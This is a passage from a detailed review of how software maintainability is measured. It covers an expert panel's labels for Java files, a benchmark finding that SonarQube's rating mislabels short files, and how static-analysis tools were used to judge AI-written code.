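The probability that the file is hard is 0.02025 / (0.02025 + 0.06075), or 25%. Ada's label outweighs the other two because both of those people often raise false alarms. The next round recalculates prevalence and error rates, counting this file as one quarter hard and three quarters fine. The probability then drops to 13%.

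The starting guess can affect the outcome. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used the method to combine labels from two LLM classifiers, started from 400 items that people had already labelled. The maintainability panel had no such labels, so its organisers set each rating's starting weight by multiplying two scores, one for plausibility and one for speed. A rating scored 0 for plausibility if it described a file as easy to maintain but also unreadable, unclear and highly complex, and 1 otherwise. The organisers measured speed in characters per second. They discarded ratings that were more than two standard deviations faster than average, gave lower scores to those that were only somewhat fast, and did not penalise slow ones.

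Dawid and Skene's model assumes that raters make errors independently of one another, given the true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a simplification of reality that has still proved very useful. The assumption is doubtful for colleagues who learned the same style rules. If they all mislabel the same files, their agreement will tend to raise the model's estimate of their accuracy.

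*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the standard model also ignores the order of the grades and differences in how hard items are to judge. With four grades, the model has to estimate twelve error rates per rater, which *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) describes as too many. The panel's members submitted only 28 ratings each on average, so estimates of each member's reliability are probably rough, even with an adapted version of the method.

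The model assigns each file a probability for each of the four grades, and the most probable grade becomes the label. The label's probability averaged 89%. It was at least 90% for 65% of the files and 44% in the least certain case. Schnappinger advises caution with these figures because they would have been different if another expert had taken part. They also depend on the model's assumptions, so an average of 89% does not mean that 89% of the labels are correct.

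The probabilities are also not shares of the vote, so a file with a probability of 95% for one grade may still have had a dissenting rater. Bertrand, Ciappelloni and colleagues (2023) read them as vote shares in *Replication and Extension of Schnappinger's Study on Human-level Ordinal Maintainability Prediction* and used them to study disagreement.

An individual expert's grade matched the consensus 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. These figures may overstate agreement, because each expert's own ratings helped form the consensus. Agreement was higher on the simpler question of whether a file was maintainable. The average expert had an F-score of 0.88 on that question, compared with 0.79 for always answering "maintainable". How tools compare with the average expert is a separate question, but when a tool disagrees with the consensus on some files, so did individual experts.

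### What the labels can and cannot show

According to Schnappinger and colleagues, two earlier models for predicting maintainability each relied on a single expert's labels. With only one rater, researchers cannot separate a flaw in the code from a personal dislike.

*Learning a Classifier for Prediction of Maintainability based on Static Analysis Tools* (Schnappinger, Osman and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier, smaller dataset built by some of the same researchers. It contains 345 classes from three systems, each graded A, B or C. According to the later paper, three experts took part. The researchers discussed their own judgements with consultants from one company in joint sessions, to make sure the labels matched the consultants' opinion. Discussion can correct oversights, but it leaves one agreed label per class and no record of who disagreed. The 2020 panel kept its members' ratings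 separate, so their disagreement can at least be measured.

The smaller dataset's definition of maintainability was broader in one respect, because it included whether a developer had to worry about hidden dependencies on other code. The 2020 panel judged each class in isolation to keep the work manageable, so its labels mostly don't reflect duplication across files or heavy dependence between classes. Even a readable file can be risky to change if many others depend on it.

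The panel provides a shared professional judgement of how a Java class looks to someone reading it. The raters' written comments suggest they noticed things a metric can easily miss, such as poor explanations and code comments that left readers unsure whether a problem had been fixed. Every file was in Java, so it is unknown whether the same standards would suit Python or C.

The panel also did no maintenance. Its labels record estimates of the future effort of maintaining a class, which is how Schnappinger and his co-authors defined maintainability. They chose older releases of some projects so that others could compare the estimates with the work that developers later had to do. *Revisiting Inter-Class Maintainability Indicators* (Gregor, Schnappinger and Pretschner), a later paper from the same Munich group, tests code metrics directly against observed maintenance effort.

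## Maintainability tools tested against the expert panel

In 2024, Borg and colleagues tested whether three commercial maintainability scores could pick out which of the 304 open-source Java files the panel had labeled hard to maintain. SonarQube's rating did worse than picking files at random. Code Health, a score from the Swedish company CodeScene, did best of the three, but a rule that only counts lines did almost as well. All three authors have ties to CodeScene.

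### How the tools calculate their scores

Each of SonarQube's rules comes with an estimated repair time. The tool adds up the estimates for all the violations in a file, then divides the total by an estimate of how long the file took to develop:

debt ratio = total repair time / (development time per line × number of lines)

SonarQube's default development time is 30 minutes per line of code. A technical debt ratio of up to 5% gets an A, up to 10% a B, up to 20% a C, up to 50% a D, and anything higher an E. The calculation follows SQALE, a method for estimating technical debt, but SonarQube has its own rules and grade boundaries.

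Thirty minutes seems like a long time to develop one line of code. A user asked about it on the forum of Sonar, the company behind SonarQube, in a thread called *Where does the 0.06 days development cost come from* (0.06 of an eight-hour day is about 29 minutes). Someone replied that the figure's origin is "a little bit lost in the mists of time", but that it is supposed to include testing and other work around the code. Administrators can change the figure.

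Microsoft's Maintainability Index descends from a formula that Oman and Hagemeister proposed in 1992, with constants calibrated on large projects at Hewlett-Packard. Microsoft put a simplified version into Visual Studio, its programming environment, in 2011:

index = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *C* − 16.2 ln *L*) × 100/171)

Here *L* is the number of lines and *C* is the cyclomatic complexity, which counts the paths through the code. *V* is the Halstead volume, which grows with the number and variety of symbols in the code. Scores of 20 or more are green, 10 to 19 yellow, and lower ones red. A file with 100 lines, a complexity of 15 and a volume of 3,000 scores 30, which is green. If all three values double, the score falls to 19, which is yellow, so the index partly measures length.

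Code Health scores each file from 1 to 10. For Java, CodeScene looks for 25 "code smells", patterns that often indicate a design problem, such as oversized classes, deeply nested logic and duplicated code. It bases the score on the number and severity of the smells, according to *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026). A file is healthy at 9 or above, gets a warning from 4 to 9, and gets an alert below 4. Borg and colleagues give no formula for combining the smells, so readers can't recompute the score by hand as they can the other two.

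### Results of the 2024 benchmark

Borg and colleagues ran SonarQube 10.0 and CodeScene 6.4 with default settings, and calculated the Maintainability Index with a code editor plug-in. SonarQube needs compiled Java files, and those for the ArgoUML project were missing from the public dataset, so the researchers built a version from 2020 after checking that its 74 relevant source files were identical to the ones the panel had read.

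For each tool they used its own boundary between good and bad: a Code Health below 9, an index below 20, or a SonarQube grade of B or worse. They also tested three alternatives. One was SonarQube's repair time without the division by size, another was a size baseline that flags files of more than 275 lines, and the third was a machine-learning model trained on the panel's labels. These are the published results for finding hard-to-maintain files:

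| Judge | Flags a file if | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Health | score is below 9 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Size baseline | it has over 275 lines | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Machine-learning model | probability passes 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SonarQube repair time | repairs take 189 minutes or more | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Maintainability Index | index is below 20 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
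| SonarQube rating | debt ratio is over 5% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The panel found 66 of the 304 files hard to maintain and 238 maintainable. The confusion matrix counts below were not published, but can be derived from these totals. They are the whole numbers that reproduce the published precision, recall and accuracy, except for the model's counts, which are approximate because its scores are averages over many runs.

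| Judge | Hard files flagged | Hard files missed | False alarms | Maintainable files passed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Health | 51 | 15 | 6 | 232 | 2.5% |
| Size baseline | 47 | 19 | 7 | 231 | 2.9% |
| Machine-learning model | about 53 | about 13 | about 11 | about 227 | about 4.6% |
| SonarQube repair time | 33 | 33 | 11 | 227 | 4.6% |
| Maintainability Index | 36 | 30 | 20 | 218 | 8.4% |
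| SonarQube rating | 8 | 58 | 62 | 176 | 26% |

SonarQube gave 70 files a B or worse, and the expert panel judged eight of them (11%) hard to maintain. Seventy files chosen at random would have included about 15 hard ones. The panel also judged 58 of the 234 files with an A (25%) hard to maintain, so in this sample a file with SonarQube's top grade was about twice as likely to be hard to maintain as a file with a lower grade.

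The rating's AUC of 0.60 is slightly better than guessing, even though its default cut-off does worse than guessing. This is probably because many short files have no violations, while long files nearly always have a few. A cut-off close to zero would then partly separate the two groups.

### Why short files get bad grades

The division by size explains most of this. Borg and colleagues show a five-line class from JSweet, a program that translates Java into JavaScript. SonarQube found three violations in it, two in how the class declares a field and one for an empty constructor, and estimated that they would take 35 minutes to fix. At 30 minutes a line, the estimated development time is 150 minutes, so the file has a debt ratio of 35/150, or 23%, and gets a D. The panel and every other method in the benchmark considered it maintainable. The same three violations in a 275-line file would give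 a ratio of 0.4% and an A.

In general, a file loses its A once estimated repairs exceed 1.5 minutes per line, which is 7.5 minutes for a five-line file and 25 hours for a 1,000-line file. Dillmann, Siebert and Trendowicz (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models for assessing code maintainability*, counted the lines in the same 304 files, excluding comments and blank lines, and found a median of 56.5. A quarter of the files had 17 lines or fewer, so 26 minutes of estimated repairs is enough for any of them to lose the A.

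The file that SonarQube rated worst was also small, and the experts thought it was fine. It had a debt ratio of 34% and 31 violations, many of which broke conventions for naming fields and ordering keywords.

SQALE's designers included the division because, without it, the files with the longest repair times would mostly be the longest files. But the panel tended to find long files hard to maintain, so correcting for length removed much of the agreement between the tool and the experts.

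Changing the settings would not fix the problem. If an administrator cut the development time assumed per line from 30 minutes to 10, every ratio would triple but the order of the files would stay the same. AUC depends only on that order, so it would remain at 0.60. Borg and colleagues say that "technical debt density", the repair time per line, has become popular in research. It is the debt ratio without the constant for development time, so it ranks files identically and has the same AUC.

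### How much of maintainability is length?

The size baseline found only four fewer hard files than Code Health and raised one more false alarm. Simple measures such as class and method size were also the most useful inputs in earlier machine-learning work. In *Human-level ordinal maintainability prediction based on static code metrics*, Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2021) trained models on the panel's labels and got an F-score of 0.91 and an AUC of 0.82. The best models used five of the 132 candidate metrics.

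Bertrand and colleagues replicated this on the public files in 2023, using 33 metrics from their own open-source tool. Their best model, which is the machine-learning model in the benchmark, had an AUC of 0.97 when they divided the files at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth. This meant it had usually been trained on other files from the same programs. When they held out whole projects instead, the AUC fell to 0.90 and varied widely between projects. This figure is fairer to compare with the original 0.82 and with commercial tools that weren't trained on these labels. Even 0.90 is probably optimistic, because it is the best result from a search through nearly 20,000 configurations.

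When Bertrand and colleagues repeated the experiments with class size as the only input, the AUC dropped from 0.97 to 0.95. The other metrics helped more when the models had to predict a file's average grade on a scale from 0 to 3. The mean squared error was 0.27 with size alone and 0.18 with all the metrics, compared with 0.91 for always guessing the overall average. Size alone seems to be enough to find most of the bad files, but less useful for judging how bad they are.

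Dillmann and colleagues, who had no part in either the benchmark or the machine-learning studies, tested whether language models could detect poor code using cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the code. In theory, code with higher cross-entropy should be harder to maintain. Before accounting for length, they found the opposite, with a coefficient of +1.15 for the link between cross-entropy and a top rating from the experts. Once they added the number of lines to the calculation, the coefficient changed to −0.80, in line with the theory. The number of lines was still the stronger predictor, and adding cross-entropy did not significantly improve on it.

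Code Health has this problem too. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 465 proposed code changes and recorded how much text the agents processed. Each extra point of Code Health was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% less text, depending on the language model. But Code Health correlated with file size at between −0.71 and −0.73, and its association with the amount of text disappeared once they adjusted for file size. They do not consider the association spurious, because Code Health uses the number of lines as an input and poor design tends to produce long files. That is reasonable, but it also means that their sample cannot show whether the score adds anything to a line count, which is what the non-collinearity criterion tests.

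A line count could do well on the panel's labels because experienced developers really do find long files hard to maintain. The panel's procedure may also have given length too much weight, since members read each file in isolation and had to say whether it needed dividing into smaller parts. The sampling may have contributed too, because it favoured files with unusual metrics and so perhaps files of extreme length. Borg and colleagues write that they identified no variable affecting both the tools and the experts, but file size is an obvious candidate.

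A line count is still not a good tool for developers, because it can suggest that a file needs splitting but not where to split it. Borg and colleagues make a fair case that a list of specific smells is more helpful. But a study that only needs labels has no use for repair advice, and line counts and smell-based tools are hard to distinguish as sources of labels.

### The conflict of interest and the missing error bars

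The paper discloses that Tornhill founded CodeScene and is the main developer of Code Health, that Borg leads the company's research, and that Ezzouhri was an intern there in 2024. CodeScene had advertised the result before the paper came out. In the company's post *6X improvement over SonarQube* (2024), Tornhill reported F-scores of 83% for Code Health and 13.3% for SonarQube, and called CodeScene "6X more accurate". The paper gives their accuracy as 0.93 and 0.61. Tornhill admits in the post that he is biased and argues that using a public dataset reduces the problem, but he doesn't mention that a line count would have scored 78%.

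The conflict of interest casts less doubt on the finding about SonarQube than on the praise of Code Health. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind the five-line file, and the code and data are public. Borg and colleagues also included the size baseline and SonarQube's repair time, both of which weaken their company's case. Their recommendation that researchers re-evaluate old findings with Code Health is more suspect, because it rests on a very small lead.

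The paper has no confidence intervals or significance tests, but the derived counts allow a rough check. Code Health classified 283 files correctly and the size baseline 278. The evidence for Code Health would be strongest if the two disagreed on only five files and Code Health was right about all five. Even then, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. So the benchmark does not establish that Code Health labels files more accurately than a line count.

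The result for SonarQube's rating is much less fragile. The 95% intervals are roughly 6% to 22% for its recall of 12%, and 21% to 32% for its false-positive rate of 26%. These intervals treat the files as independent, but they are not, because most of the hard files come from a single program, Art of Illusion. The false alarms may be clustered too. Both examples that Borg and colleagues print come from JSweet, and if that program has many tiny files of the same type, it could account for a good share of the 62 false alarms. A different set of projects might give the rating a noticeably better score, but the set would have to be very different for the rating to become a good label.

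Some of the cut-offs had an advantage because they were chosen using the same files. Borg and colleagues set the repair-time cut-off at 189 minutes because it gave the best results on these files. The 275-line rule may also have been fitted to them, since Bertrand and colleagues worked with the same files. Code Health, the Maintainability Index and the SonarQube rating all used their products' default cut-offs. This counts in Code Health's favour when its recall is compared with the baseline's, but the choice of cut-off doesn't affect AUC, which is 0.95 for both.

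Precision would also change outside this sample. If only 5% of a project's files were hard to maintain and the error rates stayed the same, about 62% of Code Health's flags and about 2% of SonarQube's would be correct.

The claim that Code Health "outperforms the average human expert" is weaker than it sounds. Code Health's F1-score for identifying maintainable files is 0.96, and the average expert's is 0.88. But on these 304 files, a judge that called every file maintainable would also score 0.88. Schnappinger's group reported 0.79 for that same rule, so their F-scores, including the one for experts, may come from a different calculation or a different set of files. The paper's 0.70 accuracy for experts is not comparable either, because it is their rate of agreement on four grades, while the tools chose between only two.

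The AUC comparison, 0.95 against 0.83, has a similar problem. A panel member chose one of four answers, whereas a tool's score can be cut at dozens of points, which tends to raise the tool's AUC. In Bertrand and colleagues' results, class size had an AUC of 0.95 as a graded score but only 0.84 as a single yes-or-no rule, barely above the experts' 0.83.

Later papers from the same research group treat the benchmark's result as settled. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* cites it as evidence that Code Health agrees with human judgement better than competing metrics and the average expert do. *QUPER-MAn* (2025), a paper on setting maintainability targets, relies on Code Health because it "outperformed the alternatives". *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment on AI coding assistants, also cites the benchmark, but changed the tool to suit small code samples. The changed version, which the benchmark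 did not test, reports a complex method at a cyclomatic complexity of 4 instead of 9, and nested logic at three levels instead of four. *Echoes of AI* also treats the score as an interval scale. The benchmark can't establish this, because it tested whether files fall on the right side of a cut-off.

### What the rating is for

Sonar describes the rating mainly as a property of a project. The worked example in Sonar's *Understanding measures and metrics*, part of the documentation for version 2026.5 of the server product, has 63,987 lines of code and 122,563 minutes of debt. Its debt ratio is 6.4%, which earns a B. Tiny files have little effect on a project's ratio; the five-line class that got a D would add about 0.01 percentage points to the ratio of a project with 10,000 lines.

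This is a partial defence. SonarQube does grade individual files, and users see those grades. But the panel labelled only files, so the benchmark does not test whether the rating can tell a well-kept project from a neglected one. Sonar's documentation offers no evidence that it can.

The formula has not changed since the benchmark. By default, version 2026.5 still uses 30 minutes per line and the same grade boundaries, so it would give a D to a five-line file with 35 minutes of repairs. Its rules may have changed, however.

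Sonar has, however, reduced the rating's role in its quality gates, the conditions that new code has to meet. According to Sonar's *Introducing New Clean as You Code criteria*, the default gate from SonarQube 10.3 onwards requires new code to have no issues, replacing the earlier conditions on ratings. Sonar explains in *Introduction to quality gates* that ratings "still allow some technical debt to sneak into your codebase". The new condition removes the division by size, but it would also reject the five-line class, which has three issues. The hosted product, SonarQube Cloud, still requires an A by default, according to its own edition of *Introduction to quality gates*.

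No independent team appears to have rerun the benchmark. The nearest thing to an outside check is *The Technical Debt Gamble* (2025), a case study of a retail company whose system consists of many small services. Eight members of the development team discussed the services and rated how severe the technical debt was in six of them, from 0 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with the output of SonarQube 10.2.1:

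| Service | Team's severity rating | SonarQube's repair time | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 2 hours 9 minutes | 0.3% |
| U | 2 or 3 | 1 day 2 hours | 1.7% |
| B | 3 | 20 minutes | 0.2% |
| AB | 4 | 10 minutes | 0.7% |
| D | 4 | 4 days 1 hour | 1.2% |
| A | 5 | 12 days | 3.0% |

All six ratios are below 5%, so every service would get an A on the default scale, from the one the team considered almost free of debt to the one whose debt it rated as severe as possible. One participant thought service B would take months to fix, whereas SonarQube's estimate was 20 minutes. The service the team rated worst did have the highest ratio.

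The comparison is not entirely fair to SonarQube. The team was rating technical debt of every kind, and much of it came from a faulty in-house framework used by most of the services, which a tool that analyses source code would not identify as a problem. Six services and one group discussion are also very little data. Still, the comparison tests the rating on whole services, which is closer to the use that Sonar describes, and the grades did not distinguish between the services.

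### Is research that relies on SonarQube in doubt?

Borg and colleagues conclude that their findings "call into question the validity" of studies that used SonarQube alone as ground truth. How far this doubt is justified depends on which SonarQube outputs a study used and for what purpose.

The concern is well supported for studies that label individual files by their grade, debt ratio or debt density. On the panel's files, those labels were worse than useless at the default cut-off because of how the formula treats file length. A study comparing two groups of files of different lengths would be especially vulnerable, since the group with shorter files could look worse just because its files are shorter.

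Studies that use total repair time have better support, since its AUC was 0.86. But a line count reached 0.95, and repair time tends to rise with length, so repair time may be little more than a noisy measure of size. Borg and colleagues did not report whether it predicts the experts' judgement among files of similar length, although their public data should make this fairly easy to test.

The benchmark is even less relevant to studies of how code changes. Graf-Vlachy and Wagner did not divide by size. They compared repair times before and after each commit, so a tool's steady bias towards long files would largely cancel out. Their study relied on trackability, which cannot be tested with the panel's labels because the panel rated only one version of each file.

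## Comparisons between tools, and AI-code studies that rely on one of them

Few projects have labels from an expert panel, so researchers more often compare static analysers with one another or check a sample of their warnings by hand. Lenarduzzi, Pecorelli and colleagues (2023) did both in *A critical comparison on six static analysis tools*. They ran the six analysers with default settings on 47 open-source Java projects from a collection released in 2013. They had started with 112, but two of the tools could not analyse them all.

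### How often six analysers flag the same code

For each pair of tools, Lenarduzzi and colleagues counted the warnings that fell in the same position and divided by the total from the tool that raised fewer. The overlap ranged from 0.14% between Checkstyle and PMD to 9.4% between FindBugs and PMD.

These percentages are probably too low. Ten pairs of tools were compared twice, with "the same position" meaning the same line or only the same class, and the figures are identical, although warnings should share a class far more often than a line. Checkstyle alone raised nearly ten million warnings in about 74,000 classes, or 130 per class, so almost every PMD warning should share a class with one of them. Lenarduzzi and colleagues also describe the counts as numbers of "rule pairs". If so, two rules that coincided a thousand times added only one to the numerator, while every warning counted towards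 the denominator.

Their comparison of individual rules is easier to interpret. In 66 pairs of rules, the warnings from one rule always coincided with warnings from the other. Two of the researchers compared what the rules were about and found that only six pairs, all between Checkstyle and PMD, concerned the same kind of problem. Both tools have a rule about missing braces, for example. In one of the other pairs, Better Code Hub's advice to automate tests overlapped completely with a Coverity Scan warning about a branch that can never run. A rule that produces only one or two warnings can easily coincide with a common one by chance.

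Low overlap between tools does not show that any of them is wrong. If FindBugs flags a risky type conversion on one line and Checkstyle flags a tab character on another, both may be right, yet their overlap is zero. Overlap does not prove accuracy either, because two tools can flag the same line for unrelated reasons or make the same mistake.

Disagreement is more informative when two tools label the same thing for the same attribute. If one labels a file maintainable and the other labels it hard to maintain, at least one label is wrong under any single definition of maintainability, but someone has to inspect the file to find out which.

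### The precision of the warnings

Two of the researchers inspected between 367 and 384 warnings from each tool to find out how many were genuine. They first worked separately, agreeing with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, and then settled their disagreements in a meeting.

| Tool | Its most common warning | Warnings checked | Genuine | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkstyle | Wrong indentation | 384 | 330 | 86% |
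| FindBugs | A type conversion that might fail | 379 | 217 | 57% |
| PMD | Code that reaches through one object to use another | 384 | 199 | 52% |
| Coverity Scan | Use of a result that might be missing | 367 | 136 | 37% |
| Better Code Hub | Code that is not "clean" | 375 | 109 | 29% |
| SonarQube | Parts of a class in an unexpected order | 384 | 69 | 18% |

With samples of this size, chance could move each figure by at most about five percentage points, so it does not explain the gap between Checkstyle and SonarQube. SonarQube's 18% is for individual warnings, so it is not comparable with the 11% precision of its whole-file ratings against the expert panel.

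Checkstyle probably did best because its rules, such as those on indentation, are simple and easy to check. Lenarduzzi and colleagues note that such warnings are hard to dispute but have little to do with how the code functions. FindBugs has a harder task, and many of its false alarms concerned type conversions that looked unsafe but could not fail because the developers had made them safe elsewhere in the program. Even a tool with high precision can be a poor source of maintainability labels if most of what it correctly reports hardly matters to the people maintaining the code.

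The two inspectors spent about 160 person-hours on roughly 2,270 warnings, or about two minutes per warning each. That is enough time to judge a warning about a missing brace, but not one about design. They also did not systematically check the projects' own conventions. Lenarduzzi and colleagues think this makes their precision figures a lower bound, but the figures could also be too high. If a project deliberately indents its code differently from Checkstyle's default style, its developers would call those warnings false. The study also used an old version of SonarQube (6.7.7), whereas Borg and colleagues tested version 10.0 against the panel.

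The researchers could not measure recall, which requires a complete list of the problems in the code. Nobody had such a list for these projects, and making one would have meant reading roughly 74,000 classes, because inspecting only the tools' warnings would miss any problem that no tool flagged.

The table doesn't show which tool is best, because it doesn't include recall. SonarQube raised at least seven times as many warnings as Coverity Scan, so even with half the precision it probably found more genuine problems. Recall is more practical to measure for labels on whole files, because experts can rate a sample that includes files the tool did not flag.

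### One metric, several values

The six analysers apply different rules, so some disagreement is expected. Tools can also disagree on a metric with the same name. *Investigating Differences and Commonalities of Software Metric Tools* (2017) reports that several tools, run on three software systems, gave different values for the same metric on the same system.

Two tools can give different values for the same code even if neither has a bug, because the definitions of metrics leave choices open. A line count may include blank lines and comments or skip them. For cyclomatic complexity, a condition such as "if a and b" may count as one decision or as two.

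The Maintainability Index exists in several versions. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models affect programming style, defines two. The standard version is Microsoft's formula without the rescaling, and it counts logical lines, which are roughly statements. The other version adds a bonus of 50 sin(√(2.4 *R*)), where *R* is the ratio of comments to code.

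A file that scores 30 on Microsoft's scale scores 51 on the standard one, and 83 on the version with the comment bonus if its comment ratio is 0.2. Rescaling keeps files in the same order, except that all negative scores become zero. The comment bonus can change the order, so a heavily commented file may score higher than a simpler one with few comments. If a study reports only "the Maintainability Index", readers can't tell whether the score reflects only the structure of the code or also how heavily it is commented.

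### AI-written code judged by a single tool

Studies of AI-written code depend heavily on these tools. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) reviews 109 papers on qualities other than correctness. It found that researchers most often assessed maintainability with static analysers and predefined metrics, and that comparisons with human code gave inconsistent results. Some studies based on static analysis reported low complexity and reasonable structure, while others that added manual review found that AI-written code could still be verbose or poorly organised. The paper also observes that researchers tend to redefine quality to suit the available tools and metrics.

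Santa Molison and colleagues used only SonarQube to compare Python programs written by GPT-4o and by humans. They concluded that GPT-4o's programs had fewer bugs and mostly took less effort to fix. They report no hand check of SonarQube's flags, although they acknowledge that its estimates may not match the effort of real developers.

Some of their percentages are also easy to misread. The "bug rates" they report for human code, of 71% to 87.5%, must be shares of all the bugs that SonarQube flagged, because at each level of difficulty the percentages for the human and three sets of AI programs add up to 100. Human programs received 89% of the bug flags on the introductory problems, which does not mean that 89% of human programs had a bug.

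Such shares depend partly on how many programs each set contains. The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model on 240 example questions and answers, then tested it on 480 questions from a collection of 10,000. They credit this version with "exceptional reliability", but its small share of the flags may partly reflect a small number of programs.

Santa Molison and colleagues also tested 15 programs from each set, and all the human-written ones passed. The further-trained model had the cleanest SonarQube results, but its pass@1 was only 0.47. Fifteen programs are too few for a precise estimate, but the SonarQube and test rankings clearly differed. SonarQube's "bugs" are patterns in the text of the code, so a program can have none and still give the wrong answer.

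Xu and colleagues used formulas instead of an analyser's rules. They took 200 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, collected 32 solutions from each of 11 models, and compared them with human submissions from before 2020. Human code scored lowest on the Maintainability Index in C and C++ and second-lowest in Python. They concluded that AI-written code tends to be more maintainable and to have fewer bugs.

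Xu and colleagues' own results are less uniform than that. In Python, every model's code had a higher cyclomatic complexity than the human code. The "bugs" are estimates from a formula, *E*^(2/3)/3000, rather than observed failures, and the effort *E* depends only on the number and variety of symbols in the program. One model's Python solutions had an average effort of 1,473, which gives an estimate of 0.04 bugs per program whether or not the programs work. Xu and colleagues did run some of the solutions, but that cannot show whether people would find them easy to maintain. They also acknowledge that contest submissions do not represent human code in general. Contestants have little reason to write code that others can maintain, so the human baseline was probably weak.

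Sun and colleagues compared human and AI repairs to real Python projects. Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-4o) attempted 300 reported issues, and all three solved the same 17. The researchers then scanned each project with CodeQL, GitHub's code analyser, and counted the new maintainability recommendations. The human repairs triggered 30, and each model's repairs triggered between 414 and 423.

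A single rule accounts for most of the 14-fold difference in recommendations between the models' repairs and the human ones. The rule flags circular imports, in which files depend on each other in a loop. It produced 360 to 365 recommendations for each model and none for the human repairs. Without it, each model would have about 50 to 60 recommendations, compared with 30 for the human repairs.

The models also probably did not introduce more than 360 separate flaws. DeepSeek's repairs added an average of 2.35 lines each, or about 40 lines across all 17 issues. GPT-4o's added seven times as many lines but triggered almost the same number of recommendations. At least ten of GPT-4o's 17 repairs triggered only two each, so most of its total must come from at most seven repairs. One import might have caused many of the warnings if it completed a circular chain of imports through many files, or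 the way the researchers scanned the projects might have caused them. Reading a few of the flagged imports should be enough to find out. Sun and colleagues reported the size of each repair alongside the CodeQL counts to reduce their dependence on one tool, and here the sizes make the counts look suspicious.

### SWE-CI: two scores with opposite verdicts

The studies so far used different code as well as different tools, so either could explain their conflicting results. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that maintain software, applied two scores to the same code.

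The benchmark has 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. In each task, two agents start from an old version of a project and try to match the behaviour of a later version, which human developers reached after an average of 233 days and 71 commits. The "architect" agent studies the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements, and the "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds, so a poor design decision in an early round can cause problems in later ones.

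Chen and colleagues compared each model's code with the human version on the tasks the model solved. They used the Maintainability Index and Pylint, an analyser that checks conventions such as line length and naming. Fifteen of the 20 models scored better than the human developers on Pylint, but all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index. If the researchers had used only one of these measures, they could have reported either that most models write better code than people or that none do, depending on which one they chose.

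They think both results are right because Pylint measures surface style and the index measures deeper structure. In their view, AI-written code is therefore "superficially clean but intrinsically complex". They add that the models changed fewer lines than the human developers did, and suggest that people used the extra lines to organise the code better.

This is plausible, because conventions about naming and line length are local and easy to imitate. But part of the result may be due to the prompt, which told the programmer agent to make only necessary changes and "not expand the scope on your own or over-develop". An agent that followed this instruction would leave the wider structure alone even if it could improve it. The human developers had no such instruction, and some of their changes may have been unrelated to the tests that defined the task. The shorter AI changes are therefore weak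 evidence that the models neglect design when they aren't told to limit their changes.

Another possibility is that one or both scores measure maintainability poorly here. Chen and colleagues do not report checking either score against human judgement. On the expert panel's Java files, the Maintainability Index did worse than a simple line count, and it may not do better on Python projects. Chen and colleagues also give no formula for their version of the index, so it is unclear whether comments affected it.

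File length also complicates the comparison. The index falls as files grow, while Pylint's default score divides violations by the number of statements, so a longer file can have more violations without scoring lower. If the human developers had split their code into smaller files, that alone could have raised their index. Comparing files of similar length would help separate this effect from differences in structure, but Chen and colleagues do not do this.

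The unanimous result on the index is also weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be. All the models worked on tasks from the same set of 100, and most solved fewer than half. Their code was compared with the same human versions, so if those versions happened to score well on the index, every model would tend to lose. The human code also came from projects with at least three years of active maintenance and more than 500 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. This may be why the index favoured people in SWE-CI and mostly favoured models in the contest programs that Xu and colleagues studied.

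SWE-CI's main measure of maintainability uses neither score. It is called EvoScore, and it tracks how many tests the code passes after each round. If a project starts with 50 tests passing and the human version passes 70, a round that ends with 60 passing scores 0.5, because it has closed half the gap. If the agents break something and only 45 tests pass, the score is −0.1, because they have lost a tenth of the tests that passed at the start. EvoScore is a weighted average of these results:

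EvoScore = Σ γ^*i* *a*(*i*) / Σ γ^*i*

Here *a*(*i*) is the result of round *i*, and a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one run scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three rounds, and another scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. When γ is 1, they tie at 0.5. When γ is 1.5, the improving run gets 0.53 and the declining one gets 0.47.

EvoScore is based on the idea that maintainable code should stay easy to change, so agents that write it should do better in later rounds. This is closer to what people mean by maintainability than a count of style violations. But the score also depends on the agent's general ability. A strong agent may keep making progress in badly organised code that would stop a weaker agent or a human newcomer, and the ranking by EvoScore largely matches the ranking by tasks solved.

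The same data could be used to test the two static scores. If the Maintainability Index or the Pylint score measures maintainability, then among runs by the same model, those that score higher on it after the early rounds should break fewer tests in the later ones. Chen and colleagues do not report this analysis, though it would give some evidence about which score to believe.

Researchers could also check a tool's results by hand. The inspection by Lenarduzzi and colleagues took about 27 person-hours per tool, which most research projects could manage. For a comparison of AI-written and human code, the inspectors should not know who wrote each file, and they should read some files that the tool did not flag. They would also have to judge how hard each file is to maintain, because confirming that an import is unused does not show that it makes the code harder to work with.

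## Whether metrics and expert ratings predict defects and maintenance effort

An expert panel records which files developers expect to be hard to maintain. Other researchers have measured how long later changes took, how many lines they touched and how many faults people found. Long files tend to take more time and have more faults, and the panel tended to rate them as hard to maintain. Once researchers allow for length, however, most of the metrics they have tested add little to the predictions.

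### Four versions of one system

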